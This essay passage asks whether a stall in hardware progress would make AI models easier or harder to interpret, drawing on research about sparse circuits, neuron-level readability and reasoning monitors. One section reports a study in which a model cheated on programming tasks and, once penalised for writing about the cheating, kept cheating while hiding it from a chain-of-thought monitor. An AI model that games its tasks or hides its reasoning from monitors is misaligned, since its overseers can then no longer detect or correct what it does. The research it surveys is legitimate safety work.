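OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, 2025). They then gave each network simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and removed every part the task didn't need. The circuit that remained for the quotation-mark task was small enough to draw. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the answer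 to the place where the text ends. The circuits in these networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of the same quality.

But models with this kind of sparsity use chips inefficiently, because their remaining weights are scattered and chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. If hardware price-performance grew 49% a year, it would take almost 12 years for the same money to buy a hundred times as much computation. At 5% a year, it would take 94 years. So a hardware stall would make it much harder to use extra computation to make models legible, contrary to the hope that a stall would favour legible systems.

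### Shorter reasoning and hidden reasoning

People can often follow a language model because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one model to watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised the watched model for writing about cheating, it often went on cheating without mentioning it.

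Models' reasoning costs money for each token, so companies have a reason to shorten it. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, asked models to use at most five words per step. On school maths problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 91.1% while its average output fell from 205 tokens to 44. Short notes like these may be easier for a person to check than longer text.

A model's reasoning is even harder to read when the steps aren't in words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed a model's internal numbers back into it without first turning them into a word. On a logic test that required planning, a small model trained this way scored 97.0% with 14 tokens and passes, compared with 77.5% and 49 tokens for written reasoning. On school maths it scored lower than written reasoning, 34.1% against 42.9%,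 though again with fewer steps. If later versions close that gap, they could reduce computation but also remove the text that monitors rely on.

Leading models are already doing more of their reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither change necessarily came from an effort to save money, since a more capable model may be able to do more before it writes anything.

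A hardware stall could make the reasoning of AI systems either easier or harder for people to read. Expensive computation would encourage shorter or hidden reasoning. But small models partly make up for their size by reasoning for longer, so a company that switched to them might have more text to monitor. The outcome would depend on whether written reasoning remained a cheap way to get a better answer.

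### Neurons that turn out to be readable

Researchers have recently become more optimistic about reading ordinary networks. The common view in 2023 was that a single neuron isn't a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons respond to unrelated things (Anthropic, 2023). Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split a model's activity into cleaner features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the original neurons give an equally sparse description. Using them directly saves the computation needed to train the second network.

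In October 2026, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treating a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity as two separate directions. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these directions had one main job, another 7% had two related ones, and about 2 to 4% remained unexplained. The percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

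At least some engineering improvements can make a network both easier to read and trainable with less compute. In Cammarata's work on image networks, almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older network, made sense. After changes meant to help deep layers learn better, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Hernandez and Brown found that the shortcuts past layers that help deep networks learn also reduced the compute needed for training.

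A convincing explanation of how a network works can still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many standard interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

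In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations of neurons could predict their activity. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A made-up explanation would be unlikely to pass these tests.

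The descriptions are most accurate when a neuron is strongly active. Their lower accuracy for weak activity matters less if that activity has little effect. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activity for each token, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. This increase is modest, but it is nearly twice the extra error at the end of Nvidia's 4-bit training run.

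Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the Gospel of John. The neuron looks like a random mixture if judged only by what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

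Understanding an answer takes much more than reading one neuron. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. At one description per second, a person would need 79 hours to read the descriptions of all the neurons needed for a single token in the largest model.

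The same study raises a doubt about mixtures of experts, whose neurons can look unusually selective because the router sends each expert similar tokens. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering program sorted the tokens instead. So some of the apparent selectivity comes from the sorting, although inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

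Overall, the evidence doesn't suggest that making general learners cheaper has made their parts harder to read. The number of parts is a more serious problem. A person can read a neuron about as easily as one of XCON's rules, but a large model has hundreds of times as many neurons as XCON had rules.

### More time to study each model

A stall might still help by slowing the arrival of new models, giving researchers longer to study each one. MYCIN is an encouraging precedent. Clancey was asking about the medicine and logic behind its rules by 1975, and the detailed account of what the rules left out appeared in 1981. A researcher who had to start again on a new system every few months might never have produced that account.

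Keeping models in use longer would help most with expensive inspections. A thorough inspection costing $1 million would work out to $2 million a year for a model used for six months, but about $330,000 a year for one used for three years. Hospitals and banks would find the lower annual cost easier to justify.

Time matters less for describing individual neurons, because AI agents can do most of that work. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Describing both directions of each one, at an assumed 10 cents per description, would cost about $270,000. A company that spends nearly $10 billion on computing in a quarter could afford to repeat this for every release. But nobody can yet buy, at that price, a reliable way to turn millions of descriptions into an account of what a model will do.

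According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to decompose networks completely, but now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misbehaviour that models don't put into words, and to find out why it happens. A hardware stall would ease some of the pressure for quick results if models stopped becoming more capable, but not if better methods kept improving them on the same chips.

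Those better methods could also set interpretability back. Once engineers had used up the easy savings, they would have more reason to try new network designs, and tools made for today's transformers might not work on them. testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the recent neuron results to carry over to the labs' unpublished designs, though perhaps only until fully recurrent networks, which repeatedly feed their results back into themselves, become normal (*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). A long stall would give researchers more time with each model only if companies kept using the same designs.
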